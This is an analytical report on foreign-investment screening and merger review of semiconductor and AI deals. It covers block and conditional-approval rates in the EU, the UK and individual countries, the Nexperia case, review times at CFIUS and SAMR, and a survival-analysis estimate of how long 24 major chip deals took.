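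If the SoftBank talks end with the office accepting a version of the deal that keeps data and intellectual property in China, the November notice was closer to a demand for conditions than to a refusal, and forecasters should expect more approvals with heavy conditions. If SoftBank has to give up the Chinese business altogether, the estimate of one in three for large deals may be too low.

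## The European Union and the United Kingdom

EU member states handled 3,136 investment-screening cases in 2024 and blocked about 13 deals, or 0.4 percent. The United Kingdom blocked or undid six deals in the three years to March 2025, equal to 0.2 percent of the 2,915 notifications in that period. Both rates understate the likelihood that a government will block a chip deal with a Chinese buyer. Four of the six British cases involved chip companies, and all four buyers had Chinese owners.

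### The Commission's totals

The European Commission's *Fifth Annual Report on the screening of foreign direct investments* (2025) gives the number of cases but reports outcomes only as rounded percentages. Governments formally screened about 41 percent of the cases, or roughly 1,286. The rest fell outside the law or needed no formal review. The outcome percentages cover only formally screened cases with a reported decision, so the numbers in this table are slightly too high if some cases were still open.

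| Outcome, 2024 | Share of decisions | Approximate number | Share of all 3,136 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared without conditions | 86% | 1,106 | 35% |
| Cleared with conditions | 9% | 116 | 3.7% |
| Withdrawn by the parties | 4% | 51 | 1.6% |
| Prohibited | 1% | 13 | 0.4% |
| Not formally screened | – | 1,850 | 59% |

The Commission puts prohibitions at "about 1%", which could mean anything from 0.5 to 1.5 percent. That implies between 6 and 19 blocked deals, or 0.2 to 0.6 percent of all cases. Including withdrawals, stopped deals make up at most 5 percent of decisions. The share could be lower because the Commission does not separate withdrawals made for commercial reasons from those made under pressure.

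Member states must notify the Commission and each other of the non-EU investments they formally screen, and in 2024 they sent 477 notifications. Part of the gap between 477 and 1,286 probably comes from investors based in the EU, whom some countries screen but the 2019 regulation generally leaves out. If all 13 blocked deals were among the 477, the block rate was 2.7 percent. That is arguably a better starting point than 0.4 or 1 percent for a buyer from outside the EU whose deal has reached a formal review.

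The Commission published its sixth annual report, covering 2025, on October 14, 2026, according to InfoEUROPA's *Sexto informe inversiones extranjeras directas en la Unión* (2026). According to Gide's summary, cases rose by half to 4,773, but outcomes barely changed. Governments cleared 87 percent without conditions and 9 percent with conditions, and prohibited about 1 percent. The remaining 3 percent were withdrawn. If governments formally screened the same share of cases as in 2024, they blocked about 20 deals.

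The number of cases has more than tripled from 1,444 in 2022, while prohibitions have stayed at about 1 percent of decisions. The Commission sees this as evidence that screening has become routine without becoming more restrictive. The figures fit that view, but they would also fit if risky buyers had been deterred from bidding.

### Sweden's filings and France's conditions

Much of the growth comes from Sweden, whose screening law took effect in December 2023. The law requires even Swedish and other EU investors to file, although the authority can prohibit only investments from outside the EU. A&O Shearman's *EU FDI screening adapts to evolving geopolitical risks* attributes the large number of Swedish cases to the law's broad scope and to companies still learning what they had to report.

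The Commission does not give Sweden's total for 2024, but its percentages imply a minimum of about 1,217 cases, nearly four in ten of the European total. Governments formally screened 1,286 cases across Europe, and outside Sweden they formally screened 67 percent of cases. If none of the 1,286 was Swedish, the other countries handled about 1,919 cases and Sweden handled the rest. Any formal reviews in Sweden would make its total higher. Without Sweden, the share of cases that ended in a block would be about 0.7 percent, assuming none of the blocks was Swedish.

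Sweden's share of all EU reviews grew slightly in 2025, to about 42 percent (Johansson 2026, *Sverige sticker ut i EU*). That would be some 2,000 cases if Johansson counts them as the Commission does. Swedish filings have risen another 20 percent this year, which will lower the EU-wide block rate per filing again without making any deal less likely to be blocked.

France, by contrast, puts conditions on about half the deals that fall under its law. The French Treasury received 418 filings in 2025 and issued 323 decisions, of which 167 concerned deals within the law's scope. It attached conditions to 49 percent of those, or about 82 deals. The share was 44 percent in 2023 and 54 percent in 2024, so there is no clear trend.

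France may account for about half or more of the EU's conditional approvals. The EU total for 2025 would be about 116 if governments formally screened no more cases than in 2024, and about 176 if they formally screened the same share of a larger caseload. France's 82 conditional approvals would be 71 percent of the lower total or 47 percent of the higher one. The other 26 countries would have imposed conditions in only 3 to 5 percent of their formal reviews. These estimates assume that the Commission counts French decisions the same way the French Treasury does.

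A buyer of a French chip designer should therefore expect conditions about half the time, far more often than the European average of 9 percent. However, the French rate covers a wide mix of deals, and the Treasury gives no separate rate for research in critical technologies, the category that includes semiconductors and AI. That category made up 11 percent of French authorisations in 2025, or about 18 deals.

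### Other national figures

National totals aren't directly comparable because countries count different things as a case. Germany's economics ministry examined 306 deals in 2022 and 257 in 2023, but the Commission's report implies that Germany notified very few formal reviews in 2024. Spain, Austria, Italy and France sent 76 percent of the 477 notifications, and Germany, the Netherlands and Lithuania sent another 8 percent, or about 38. Each of those three sent more than ten, so Germany can't have sent many more than 20. It evidently closes the great majority of its cases before the formal stage.

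The Netherlands, whose general screening law took effect only in June 2023, is in the same range, with between 11 and about 20 notifications. At the other extreme, Italy received 496 filings in 2021, 608 in 2022 and 577 in 2023 under its "golden power" law, which covers many purchases by Italian companies as well as foreign ones.

Belgian authorities reviewed 100 deals in 2024–25 and rejected none, according to Chambers' *100 deals, zero rejections*. Nine involved dual-use technologies, which have both civilian and military uses. Zero rejections in 100 cases is still consistent with a true rejection rate of up to about 3 percent, so Belgium may be no more lenient than its neighbours.

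| Country | Period | Cases | Known blocks | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2021 | 496 | 3 | 0.6% |
| Germany | 2022 | 306 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Belgium | 2024–25 | 100 | 0 | 0% |

The Italian and German figures include only blocks that became public, so both rates are minimums. Two of the three blocks in each country involved companies that make chips or chipmaking machines. The others involved a seed producer in Italy and a maker of medical ventilators in Germany.

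### The United Kingdom

The British figures are easier to use because the annual reports track deals from notification to final order, which can impose conditions on a deal or block it.

| Year to March | Notifications | Call-ins | Final orders | Blocks and forced sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 866 | 65 | 15 | 5 |
| 2024 | 906 | 41 | 5 | 0 |
| 2025 | 1,143 | 56 | 17 | 1 |
| Total | 2,915 | 162 | 37 | 6 |

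Over the three years the government called in about one deal for every 18 notifications. It issued a final order in 23 percent of the cases it called in, stopping the deal in 3.7 percent and imposing conditions in about 19 percent. A call-in therefore raises the risk of a block from about one in 500 to about one in 27.

As with CFIUS, the annual numbers are too small to show a trend. The government stopped six deals in the three years, five of them in the first year through orders issued in the second half of 2022. The block rate was 0.6 percent of notifications in that first year and zero in the next, so a forecast based on one year would depend heavily on which year it used.

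The annual reports do not have enough detail to calculate a separate rate for chips. The mandatory notification rules list 17 sensitive fields, and chip companies fell under "advanced materials" or "computing hardware", which also include other businesses. In July 2025 the government proposed a separate category for semiconductors, which would make future counts more useful.

Artificial intelligence has its own category, but none of the six stopped deals involved a developer of AI models. The closest was the University of Manchester's plan to license vision-sensing technology to a Beijing company, which the government blocked in July 2022. The technology lets a camera's sensor process images without sending them to a separate computer. The case shows that the British law covers licenses as well as purchases of companies. In the remaining case, the government forced LetterOne, an investment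 firm with Russian founders, to sell Upp, a regional broadband company.

### The European and British chip cases

Eight European deals for chip companies, chip factories or chipmaking equipment have ended in a public block or forced sale since 2021.

| Year | Country | Target | Business | Buyer | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Italy | LPE | Machines that grow crystal layers on wafers | Shenzhen Invenland (China) | Block |
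| 2021 | Italy | Applied Materials' Italian screen-printing unit | Production equipment, chiefly for solar cells | Zhejiang Jingsheng (China) | Block |
| 2022 | Germany | Elmos's Dortmund factory | Car chips | Silex (Sweden, Chinese-owned) | Block |
| 2022 | Germany | ERS Electronic | Temperature control for wafer testing | A Chinese investor | Block |
| 2022 | UK | Pulsic | Chip design software | Super Orange (Hong Kong) | Block |
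| 2022 | UK | Newport Wafer Fab | Chip factory | Nexperia (Netherlands, Chinese-owned) | Forced sale |
| 2022 | UK | HiLight Research | Chips for optical links | SiLight (Shanghai) | Block |
| 2024 | UK | FTDI | USB interface chips | FTDI Holding (Chinese-owned) | Forced sale |

The Applied Materials unit is a borderline case because most of its machines serve the solar industry. GlobalWafers' bid for Siltronic is not included because it lapsed when German approval did not arrive before the deadline, and no authority prohibited it. The Aixtron deal is not included because the formal order against it came from the United States.

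Every buyer in the table had Chinese or Hong Kong owners. Two of them, Silex and Nexperia, were European companies with European management, but neither government gave that much weight. In the cases of LPE, Elmos and Newport Wafer Fab, the governments objected to the particular buyer and were willing to let another foreign company own the business. The Dutch chip equipment maker ASM International bought LPE in 2022. The American company Littelfuse agreed to pay €93 million for the Elmos factory, compared with the €85 million Silex had offered, and Vishay, also American, paid $177 million for Newport.

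The Elmos case also shows that a government's early signals can be unreliable. For most of a ten-month review, the German ministry indicated that it would approve the sale with conditions, and it sent the parties a draft approval. It prohibited the deal on November 9, 2022, the same day it prohibited the ERS investment, after political opposition to Chinese purchases had grown.

Chip deals make up a far larger share of blocks than of filings. The EU handled 1,444 cases in 2022, so a 1 percent block rate on formal reviews implies roughly six to ten blocks across the EU. The Elmos and ERS deals alone would account for between a fifth and a third of them. Chip companies must have made up a far smaller share of filings, since all of manufacturing accounted for only a quarter of the notifications governments sent to the Commission in 2024.

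The Commission closed 92 percent of the 2024 notifications within 15 days and reviewed the other 8 percent, about 38 deals, in depth. Half of those deals were in manufacturing. Among the in-depth cases involving critical technologies, 21 percent concerned semiconductors, 37 percent defence and 16 percent aerospace. These percentages are consistent with a total of 19 cases, four of them about semiconductors. About five cases fell into a residual category that combined artificial intelligence with robotics and other technologies. The Commission issued a formal opinion on fewer than 2 percent of all notifications, or at most nine deals.

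Nobody outside government can calculate how often chip deals are blocked, because no authority publishes the number it reviewed. The eight cases do support the narrower claim that a Chinese buyer of a European chip company is many times more likely to be blocked than buyers in general. No chip deal by a buyer from the United States, Japan or another EU country is publicly known to have been blocked. Investors from the United States accounted for 40 percent of the deals notified in 2024, about 191, and those from China and Hong Kong for 9 percent, about 43.

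Seven of the eight orders date from 2021 and 2022. Chinese buyers remained active in Europe after that, and their share of notifications rose from 6 percent in 2023 to 9 percent in 2024. But they may have stopped bidding for chip companies, which would leave few deals to block. The small number of recent orders is therefore poor evidence that a new Chinese bid for a chip company would succeed.

### Nexperia

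The Dutch government intervened at Nexperia in 2025, years after the company's sale, using a law unrelated to investment screening. Nexperia, based in Nijmegen, makes simple chips such as transistors and diodes that cars and appliances use in large numbers. The Dutch chipmaker NXP sold it to Chinese investors in 2017, and Wingtech, a Shanghai-listed electronics company, took control in 2019.

The Netherlands had no general screening law then. The 2023 law lets the economics ministry review some earlier deals, but only those from September 2020 onwards, so the ministry could not review Wingtech's purchase of Nexperia. It did use that power to review Nexperia's takeover of Nowi, a Delft chip start-up, after the deal had closed, and let it stand in November 2023.

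In December 2024 the United States put Wingtech, Nexperia's owner, on its Entity List, which bars companies from supplying listed firms with American technology without a license. On September 29, 2025, it extended the restriction to any company at least half owned by a listed one, including Nexperia. According to Dutch court documents, American officials had already told the Dutch that Nexperia's Chinese chief executive would probably have to leave before the company could get an exemption.

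The next day the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law meant to secure supplies in an emergency. No minister had used it in this way before. His order let him block or reverse Nexperia's decisions about its assets, staff and operations, while normal production continued. He cited serious governance failures and the risk that production capacity and know-how would leave Europe.

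In early October, at the request of Nexperia's European managers, the Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal suspended the company's chief executive, Wingtech founder Zhang Xuezheng. It also placed almost all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under an independent administrator, which left Wingtech as the owner but without control of the company.

China responded on October 4 by banning Nexperia's Chinese operation from exporting its products. Most of the chips that Nexperia makes in Europe go to a plant in Dongguan for packaging, so the ban cut off supplies to carmakers around the world. Honda stopped production at a Mexican factory, and European manufacturers warned that they had only weeks of stock.

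The export ban eased in November, after the American and Chinese presidents met and the United States agreed to suspend its ownership rule. On November 19 Karremans suspended his order, calling this a show of goodwill. The court's measures stayed in place, and in February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered a full investigation of Nexperia's management and kept Zhang suspended. By then the company had in practice split, with the Dutch side no longer sending wafers to Dongguan and the Chinese side looking for domestic suppliers.

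Nexperia does not count as a block under either the strict or the broad rule, because nobody forbade the acquisition or ordered Wingtech to sell. If the Dutch courts or government eventually force a sale, it will count as a block, dated to that order. Until then it belongs in a separate list of interventions in companies that foreigners already own. That list is too short to yield a useful rate, but the case shows that a government can intervene after a purchase it had no power to screen. It also shows how hard such a step is to sustain when the company's production runs through the buyer's country. The minister suspended his order after seven weeks, far sooner than any court could have ruled on it.

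### What the 2026 regulation changes

The new EU regulation, which applies from January 2028, will affect chip and AI deals mainly through its minimum list of sectors and its wider definition of a foreign investor. Agence Europe's *EU Council approves new framework on screening foreign direct investments* (2026) mentions both.

Under the new definition, a company based in the EU counts as foreign if someone outside the EU ultimately controls it, as Mondaq's *A further step towards EU coordinated foreign direct investment screening* explains. Silex, which bid for the Elmos factory, was such a company, based in Sweden with a Chinese parent. Germany blocked that deal under its own law, but it later became uncertain whether EU law allowed such blocks. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Hungary for stopping Xella, a German-owned group with a parent in Bermuda, from buying a Hungarian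 quarry company. The court held that the 2019 regulation did not generally cover buyers established in the EU, and that a gravel supplier was not important enough to justify the restriction. The 2026 regulation gives governments a much firmer basis for reviewing purchases like Silex's.

The number of reviews should rise because purchases through European subsidiaries will add cases, as will the minimum list in countries whose current laws are narrower. The law firm Kinstellar names Czechia as one such country, in contrast to Romania and Austria, which receive the most filings in central and eastern Europe. The effect on chip deals will be smaller in Germany, France, Italy and the Netherlands, which have most of Europe's chip companies and already screen semiconductor deals. The effect on AI deals will be smaller still, at least at first, because very few companies established in the EU train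 models with systemic risk. The best known, Mistral, is French, and France already screens AI.

The share of reviews that end in a block or conditions will probably stay level or fall, because compulsory filing brings in many harmless deals along with the few that worry governments. European cases rose 73 percent between 2023 and 2024, from 1,808 to 3,136. Formal reviews rose only from about 1,010 to 1,290, and estimated blocks from 10 to 13, so the share of all cases that ended in a block fell from about 0.6 to 0.4 percent.

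Two things could instead lead to more intervention. The deciding country must wait for comments from other governments and the Commission, which could raise objections it would not have raised itself. In 2024, other governments commented on only about 3 percent of notified deals, so this effect would have to grow a lot to matter. Parliament and the Commission also issued a joint declaration alongside the regulation, according to Mondaq, calling for further action to impose conditions on foreign investment that would create strategic dependencies. A law of that kind would directly change how often deals face conditions, which the screening regulation does not.

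## How long reviews take and how delay ends deals

Most reviews end in approval, but official figures understate how long they take. CFIUS reports a median of 45 days for the notices it closed in the review stage in 2025 and 91 days for those it closed in investigation. Yet more than half of 24 well-known chip and AI deals since 2015 were still undecided a year after the parties announced them. Four collapsed because the contract expired before a government had decided.

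### Official days and calendar days

At least half of the cases CFIUS investigated took all the time the law allows. The average was 83 days, below the median because some cases finished early. These figures leave out the time before CFIUS accepts a notice, days when a lapse in government funding suspended the deadline, and time spent on any earlier notice for the same deal.

In a hypothetical deal moving at the speeds CFIUS reports, the parties submit a draft notice on June 2, 2025. CFIUS comments within about five business days, the parties take a week to revise, and CFIUS accepts the final version three business days later. CFIUS and the parties can't agree on conditions by the end of the investigation, so the parties withdraw and refile the notice.

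| Step | Dates | Calendar days | Days on the CFIUS clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft, comments and acceptance | June 2 to June 20 | 18 | 0 |
| First review and investigation | June 20 to September 18 | 90 | 90 |
| Withdrawal and refiling | September 18 to 22 | 4 | 0 |
| Second review | September 22 to December 19 | 88 | 45 |
| Second investigation | December 19 to February 6, 2026 | 49 | 45 |
| Total | | 249 | 180 |

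The parties waited 249 days, but the statistics would show one withdrawn notice and another that closed after 90 days. Government shutdowns accounted for 47 of the 249 days, so the deal would have taken more than six months even without them. A notice still open on February 14, 2026 could have been delayed by up to 76 more days, because funding for the Department of Homeland Security, a committee member, lapsed until the end of April.

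Refiling is becoming more common. According to Clifford Chance's *CFIUS Annual Report 2025 Key Takeaways* (2026), parties refiled 18 percent of notices in 2023, 20 percent in 2024 and 25 percent in 2025. CFIUS used its 15-day extension eight times in 2025, compared with two times in 2024. The government shutdown may explain part of both 2025 increases.

CFIUS asked for a full notice after 36 of the 140 short-form declarations in 2025, and HSF Kramer points out that such a request lengthens the whole process. By then the parties have spent about a week waiting for CFIUS to accept the declaration and 30 days waiting for its answer.

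### How long SAMR and the other reviewers take

SAMR clears simplified cases about 19 days after accepting them, according to Skadden's *China Is Clearing More Global Deals* (2025), but it first takes four to six weeks to check the file, so the parties wait seven to nine weeks in all. Cases under the normal procedure typically take three to six months, according to Yin's *What to Expect of Chinese Merger Control Reviews of Global Semiconductor Deals* (2023).

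Approvals with conditions take much longer. Chambers' *Investing In... 2026* gives an average of 364 days for 2022 and 363 for 2023. The only such case in 2024 took 475 days, and two from 2025 took 503 and 631 days.

The 180-day limit has never constrained these cases much. Clifford Chance (2025) lists 26 conditional approvals, seven of them for chip deals, in which the parties withdrew and refiled because SAMR or its predecessor had run out of time. Since August 2022 SAMR has paused the clock in such cases instead of having the parties refile, but reviews have not become shorter. In the five conditional cases of 2025, the pauses lasted from two months to more than 17 months, according to Huld.

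Much of the waiting also happens before the formal review period starts. The Chilean companies Codelco and SQM signed their lithium venture in May 2024 and filed in October, but SAMR accepted the filing only in January 2025 (Emch 2026). SAMR accepted Synopsys's filing almost seven months after requesting one.

*Lessons from SAMR's Recent Merger Clearances* (Monaghan, Shan and Wang, 2022) gives two reasons why SAMR's reviews are slow. SAMR consults ministries, trade associations, customers and competitors, and any of them can raise objections that complicate the review. It also had only 40 to 50 antitrust officials in 2021, while the European Commission's competition department had about 15 times as many.

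Chip deals have not always been slower than others. Among the six conditional approvals that Monaghan and colleagues examined, the four chip deals averaged 395 days from filing and the other two averaged 299. PYMNTS's *A Reflection on China's Merger Reviews* reports the opposite for 2016 to 2020, when conditional chip cases averaged 230 days and the rest 293. The two sources may not start counting on the same day, but that would not explain why the order reversed. A more likely cause is rivalry with the United States over chips, which grew sharply between the two periods.

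Single cases are the best evidence for most other reviewers.

| Reviewer | Time taken | Case or measure |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese security review | 109 days | Meta and Manus, from the commerce ministry's first statement to the prohibition |
| Germany's economics ministry | Almost 14 months, without a decision | GlobalWafers and Siltronic |
| Germany's economics ministry | 330 days | Elmos's factory, from announcement to block |
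| United Kingdom | 175 days | Newport Wafer Fab, from call-in to the order to sell |
| European Commission, investment screening | 15 days or less in 92% of cases | Its own part only; the member state still has to decide |

The German and British cases were among the hardest those governments have handled, so ordinary reviews there are much faster.

### Twenty-four deals since 2015

This table measures the time from the announcement or signing of each deal to its end. A deal ends when the last approval arrives, when a government prohibits it, when the parties give up, or when the contract's long-stop date passes with an approval missing. In some deals, such as AMD and Xilinx, both companies are American but needed approval abroad.

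| Buyer and target | Start | End | Days | Outcome | Last reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NXP, Freescale | Mar 2, 2015 | Nov 25, 2015 | 268 | Approved | China and US, same day |
| Grand Chip, Aixtron | May 23, 2016 | Dec 2, 2016 | 193 | Blocked | US |
| Infineon, Wolfspeed | Jul 14, 2016 | Feb 16, 2017 | 217 | Dropped | US |
| Qualcomm, NXP | Oct 27, 2016 | Jul 25, 2018 | 636 | Expired | China |
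| Canyon Bridge, Lattice | Nov 3, 2016 | Sep 13, 2017 | 314 | Blocked | US |
| Bain group, Toshiba Memory | Sep 28, 2017 | May 17, 2018 | 231 | Approved | China |
| Broadcom, Qualcomm | Nov 6, 2017 | Mar 12, 2018 | 126 | Blocked | US |
| KLA, Orbotech | Mar 19, 2018 | Feb 13, 2019 | 331 | Approved | China |
| Renesas, IDT | Sep 11, 2018 | Mar 22, 2019 | 192 | Approved | US |
| Nvidia, Mellanox | Mar 11, 2019 | Apr 16, 2020 | 402 | Approved | China |
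| Infineon, Cypress | Jun 3, 2019 | Apr 8, 2020 | 310 | Approved | China |
| Applied Materials, Kokusai | Jul 1, 2019 | Mar 19, 2021 | 627 | Expired | China |
| Cisco, Acacia | Jul 9, 2019 | Jan 14, 2021 | 555 | Approved | China |
| Nvidia, Arm | Sep 13, 2020 | Feb 7, 2022 | 512 | Dropped | Several still open |
| SK hynix, Intel's flash memory | Oct 19, 2020 | Dec 19, 2021 | 426 | Approved | China |
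| AMD, Xilinx | Oct 26, 2020 | Feb 9, 2022 | 471 | Approved | China, then a renewed US clearance |
| GlobalWafers, Siltronic | Dec 9, 2020 | Jan 31, 2022 | 418 | Expired | Germany |
| Silex, Elmos's factory | Dec 14, 2021 | Nov 9, 2022 | 330 | Blocked | Germany |
| Intel, Tower | Feb 15, 2022 | Aug 15, 2023 | 546 | Expired | China |
| MaxLinear, Silicon Motion | May 5, 2022 | Jul 26, 2023 | 447 | Approved, then dropped | China |
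| Synopsys, Ansys | Jan 16, 2024 | Jul 14, 2025 | 545 | Approved | China |
| Axcelis, Veeco | Oct 1, 2025 | Pending | 430 so far | – | Waiting for China |
| SoftBank, ABB Robotics | Oct 8, 2025 | Pending | 423 so far | Chinese part blocked | Still in talks |
| Meta, Manus | Dec 29, 2025 | Apr 27, 2026 | 119 | Blocked after closing | China |

The day counts for the two pending deals run to December 5, 2026. Monaghan and colleagues report that AMD waited 391 days for SAMR, but the dates in their article give a wait of 452 days. Correcting this raises their average time from signing to Chinese clearance for the six deals from 430 days to 440.

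### How a contract runs out

If an approval is still missing when the long-stop date passes, a company that wants to leave the deal doesn't have to show that the authority objects to it.

Many contracts extend the closing deadline once or twice if only a regulator's approval is outstanding. After that, both companies must agree to an extension, so the less willing one can ask for better terms. In January 2021, Acacia, a maker of optical networking parts, tried to terminate its merger with Cisco as soon as the deadline passed. Cisco went to court in Delaware, arguing that an email from a SAMR official the day before had been the missing approval. The companies settled within a week for about $4.5 billion, roughly two-thirds more than the original price.

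Delay is also expensive for the buyer. Banks commit to lend only for a fixed period and charge to extend it, and a buyer that borrows early pays interest on money it cannot yet use. If a company borrows $20 billion and earns one percentage point less on the cash than it pays in interest, every three months of delay costs it $50 million.

Approvals from other countries can expire during a long review. A US merger clearance lasts one year, so both Qualcomm and AMD had to obtain theirs again while they waited for China's approval.

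Most large contracts also include a reverse termination fee, which the buyer pays the target if regulators do not approve the deal in time. The fee makes the buyer more willing to extend the deadline, but it also makes it easier for the target to leave.

A deal can fail even after regulators approve it. SAMR approved MaxLinear's purchase of Silicon Motion, which makes controller chips for storage drives, after 447 days. By then the memory market had slumped. MaxLinear terminated the contract on the day of the approval, saying that Silicon Motion had not met other conditions, which Silicon Motion disputed.

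### Qualcomm and NXP

Qualcomm agreed in October 2016 to buy NXP, a Dutch maker of chips for cars, in a deal worth about $47 billion including debt. Fortune (2016) reported that Qualcomm planned to pay with cash and new borrowing and to close the deal by the end of 2017.

By January 2018, Qualcomm's purchase of NXP had eight of the nine approvals it needed, all but China's (Qualcomm, 2018). In April the Chinese commerce ministry, which was then handing merger control to SAMR, asked the companies to withdraw and refile. They did, and moved the long-stop date from April 25 to July 25. Qualcomm also promised to pay NXP the termination fee by the morning of July 26 if any approval was still missing.

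The new filing gave the Chinese authority up to 180 more days, until about mid-October. The contract would expire more than two months before that deadline. The authority still hadn't decided on July 25, and Qualcomm ended the deal and paid NXP $2 billion, about 4 percent of the original price.

SAMR said afterwards that Qualcomm's proposed remedies had not resolved its competition concerns. That may be true, because both companies were large suppliers of chips that phone makers use together. But the review coincided with a trade war. The United States had banned sales to the Chinese phone company ZTE in April and imposed its first large tariffs on Chinese goods less than three weeks before the deadline. In December 2018, after Qualcomm had abandoned the deal, the White House said that President Xi was open to approving it if the companies presented it again. Heads of state do not normally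 offer a competition authority's approval in trade talks, so the statement is strong evidence that the decision was partly political.

### Intel and Tower

Intel agreed in February 2022 to buy Tower Semiconductor, an Israeli company that makes chips to other firms' designs, for $5.4 billion. Intel expected to close in about 12 months. It had the cash, so neither borrowing costs nor an expiring loan can explain what followed.

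Intel and Tower Semiconductor extended the deadline for their deal twice while they waited for approval from SAMR, China's market regulator, according to Windows Central's *Intel's $5.4 billion purchase of Tower Semiconductor is supposed to go through* (2023). They moved it from February to June 2023, then to August 15. Tower Semiconductor's *Tower Announces Termination of Intel Acquisition Agreement* (2023) says Tower had received "no indications" about the missing approval by then. The companies terminated the contract the next day, and Intel paid Tower $353 million, or 6.5 percent of the purchase price.

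SAMR never published a decision, an objection or a list of conditions, so outsiders can't tell whether it wanted to stop the deal between Intel and Tower. The deal's failure was easier to predict, because the companies had already extended the deadline twice without a sign of progress, and a third extension would have kept Tower's plans on hold for little in return. Three weeks after dropping the deal, they agreed that Tower would install its own equipment in an Intel factory in New Mexico, which gave them a small part of what they had expected from the merger.

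### Applied Materials and Nvidia

Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking machines, also ran out of time waiting for China's approval. It agreed in July 2019 to buy its Japanese competitor Kokusai Electric for $2.2 billion and extended the contract several times. The value of chip-equipment companies rose sharply during the wait, and in January 2021 Applied raised its offer to $3.5 billion to save the deal. China had still not approved it by the new deadline in March, and Applied paid a $154 million termination fee to Kokusai's owner, the investment firm KKR.

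Nvidia's attempt to buy the British chip designer Arm from SoftBank for up to $40 billion lasted 512 days, but it is a poor example of a deal ended by delay. Xue and Gu (2021), in *China Tougher Merger Control Enforcement in the Semiconductor Industry*, expected China's approval to be among the hardest to get. Western authorities acted before China did. Britain and the European Union opened in-depth investigations, and the US Federal Trade Commission sued to block the purchase in December 2021. The companies gave up two months later, before their contract expired, and SoftBank kept $1.25 billion that Nvidia had paid in advance.

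### Counting deals that have not ended

Any estimate of how long reviews take has to include pending deals, even though nobody knows yet when their reviews will end. Medical researchers face the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. They use survival analysis, which estimates the share of patients still alive after a given time and uses each living patient's record for as long as the study followed them.

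For mergers, the equivalent is the share of deals still undecided. Axcelis and Veeco had waited 430 days by December 5, 2026, so their review will last longer than that, but nobody knows how much longer. Excluding the deal from the data would lose this information, and recording the review as finished on day 430 would be wrong.

The standard method, Kaplan–Meier, starts with an estimate of 100 percent. Each time one of the n deals still being followed ends, the estimate falls by 1/n of its current value. A pending deal leaves the group on its last known day without lowering the estimate. The example below uses every third row of the table, starting with the first, so that outcomes don't affect which deals are chosen.

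| Day | Event | Deals followed until then | Share still undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 126 | Broadcom–Qualcomm blocked | 8 | 7/8 = 87.5% |
| 268 | NXP–Freescale approved | 7 | 87.5% × 6/7 = 75% |
| 402 | Nvidia–Mellanox approved | 6 | 75% × 5/6 = 62.5% |
| 430 | Axcelis–Veeco still pending | 5 | 62.5% |
| 471 | AMD–Xilinx approved | 4 | 62.5% × 3/4 = 46.9% |
| 546 | Intel–Tower expired | 3 | 46.9% × 2/3 = 31.3% |
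| 555 | Cisco–Acacia approved | 2 | 31.3% × 1/2 = 15.6% |
| 636 | Qualcomm–NXP expired | 1 | 0% |

The share of deals still undecided is 88 percent after six months, 75 percent after 12 and 31 percent after 18. Excluding Axcelis–Veeco would lower the last two figures to 71 and 29 percent. With only eight deals, a single date can change the results substantially. Intel's contract with Tower expired exactly 18 months after signing, so the share a week earlier is 47 percent instead of 31.

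The same steps for all 24 deals give 92 percent after six months, 54 percent after 12 and 15 percent after 18. These are better estimates, although the method assumes that pending deals will turn out like others that lasted as long. That assumption is doubtful for SoftBank's purchase, which China has already partly prohibited.

Eleven of the 24 deals ended within a year, with five approvals, five prohibitions and one withdrawal. Another eleven ended later. None of these was prohibited, but only five closed. Four contracts expired, the parties dropped Nvidia–Arm, and MaxLinear walked away after approval. In this group, then, governments that prohibited a deal did so fairly early, while slower deals mostly failed because a contract expired or a party gave up. The exception is orders against purchases that nobody filed for review, which can come years after closing.

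### Is China usually last?

Excluding the five prohibited deals and the two still pending, 17 remain. China was the last to decide in 12 of them, or 71 percent, not counting AMD's renewed American clearance. The United States was last in two and Germany in one. In the other two, either China and the United States approved on the same day or several reviews were still open. Because the sample is small, the true share of deals in which China decides last could plausibly be anywhere from 44 to 90 percent.

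Monaghan and colleagues found the same pattern in their six cases. SAMR was the last competition authority to decide in five of them, including all four chip deals, and it was the only one to demand remedies in the chip deals. Investment reviews can finish even later than SAMR's review, as Germany's did in the Siltronic case.

China appears to be the last country to approve deals partly because the deals it approves with conditions get the most attention. Eight of the nine deals in which China was the last to approve carried Chinese conditions, and SAMR describes such cases in detail and lawyers write about them. PYMNTS counts 72 chip deals that China reviewed from 2016 to 2020, only six of them with conditions. Yin counts 26 chip deals among SAMR's 727 reviews in 2021, and about 42 percent of those chip deals went through the normal procedure. Most of the others probably cleared within about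 two months. China may well have been the last to approve many of those too, because its easy cases take longer than the 30-day American waiting period, but it would have delayed closing by weeks rather than a year.

The same bias inflates the review times. If Qualcomm–NXP and all six conditional deals from 2016 to 2020 took more than a year, and the other 66 did not, then seven of 73 chip deals, or about 10 percent, were undecided after 12 months, compared with 54 percent in the table of famous deals. The true share may be lower, because Infineon–Cypress and KLA–Orbotech received conditional approval in under a year. It could also be higher if other companies abandoned deals during long reviews without publicity.

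Ordinary purchases can go through quickly. AMD completed its $665 million purchase of the Finnish AI company Silo AI 33 days after announcing it in 2024, and SoftBank took 49 days to buy Arm in 2016. The 54 percent figure suits a merger of large chip companies with overlapping or complementary products and many Chinese customers. For such a deal, Huld advises planning for at least six months beyond SAMR's statutory limit, or about a year in total. A year would have just covered the average conditional case of 2022 and 2023, but the two 2025 cases that Chambers timed took at least four months longer.

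## Deals that the official records do not show

The rates so far leave out purchases that companies dropped before filing because their lawyers expected a refusal.

Suppose companies consider 100 foreign purchases in a year. They drop 30 on legal advice and file the other 70, of which the government stops three. The recorded rate is 3 out of 70, or 4.3 percent, but screening may have prevented up to 33 of the 100 purchases. The true share is probably lower, because some of the 30 would have failed over price anyway and because lawyers can be too cautious. If the government would have refused 20 of the 30, it would have stopped 23 purchases in all, and its law deterred ten that it would have allowed.

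For an announced deal, a forecaster should start from the 4.3 percent, because the parties have already taken legal advice and gone ahead. The 33 percent includes the risk that they give up before announcing, which no longer applies. For a purchase that nobody has announced, such as a Gulf fund buying most of an American AI developer by the end of 2028, the forecaster should count the risks both before and after announcement, which leave only 67 of the 100 purchases closing. The forecaster also has to estimate how likely anyone is to consider the purchase.

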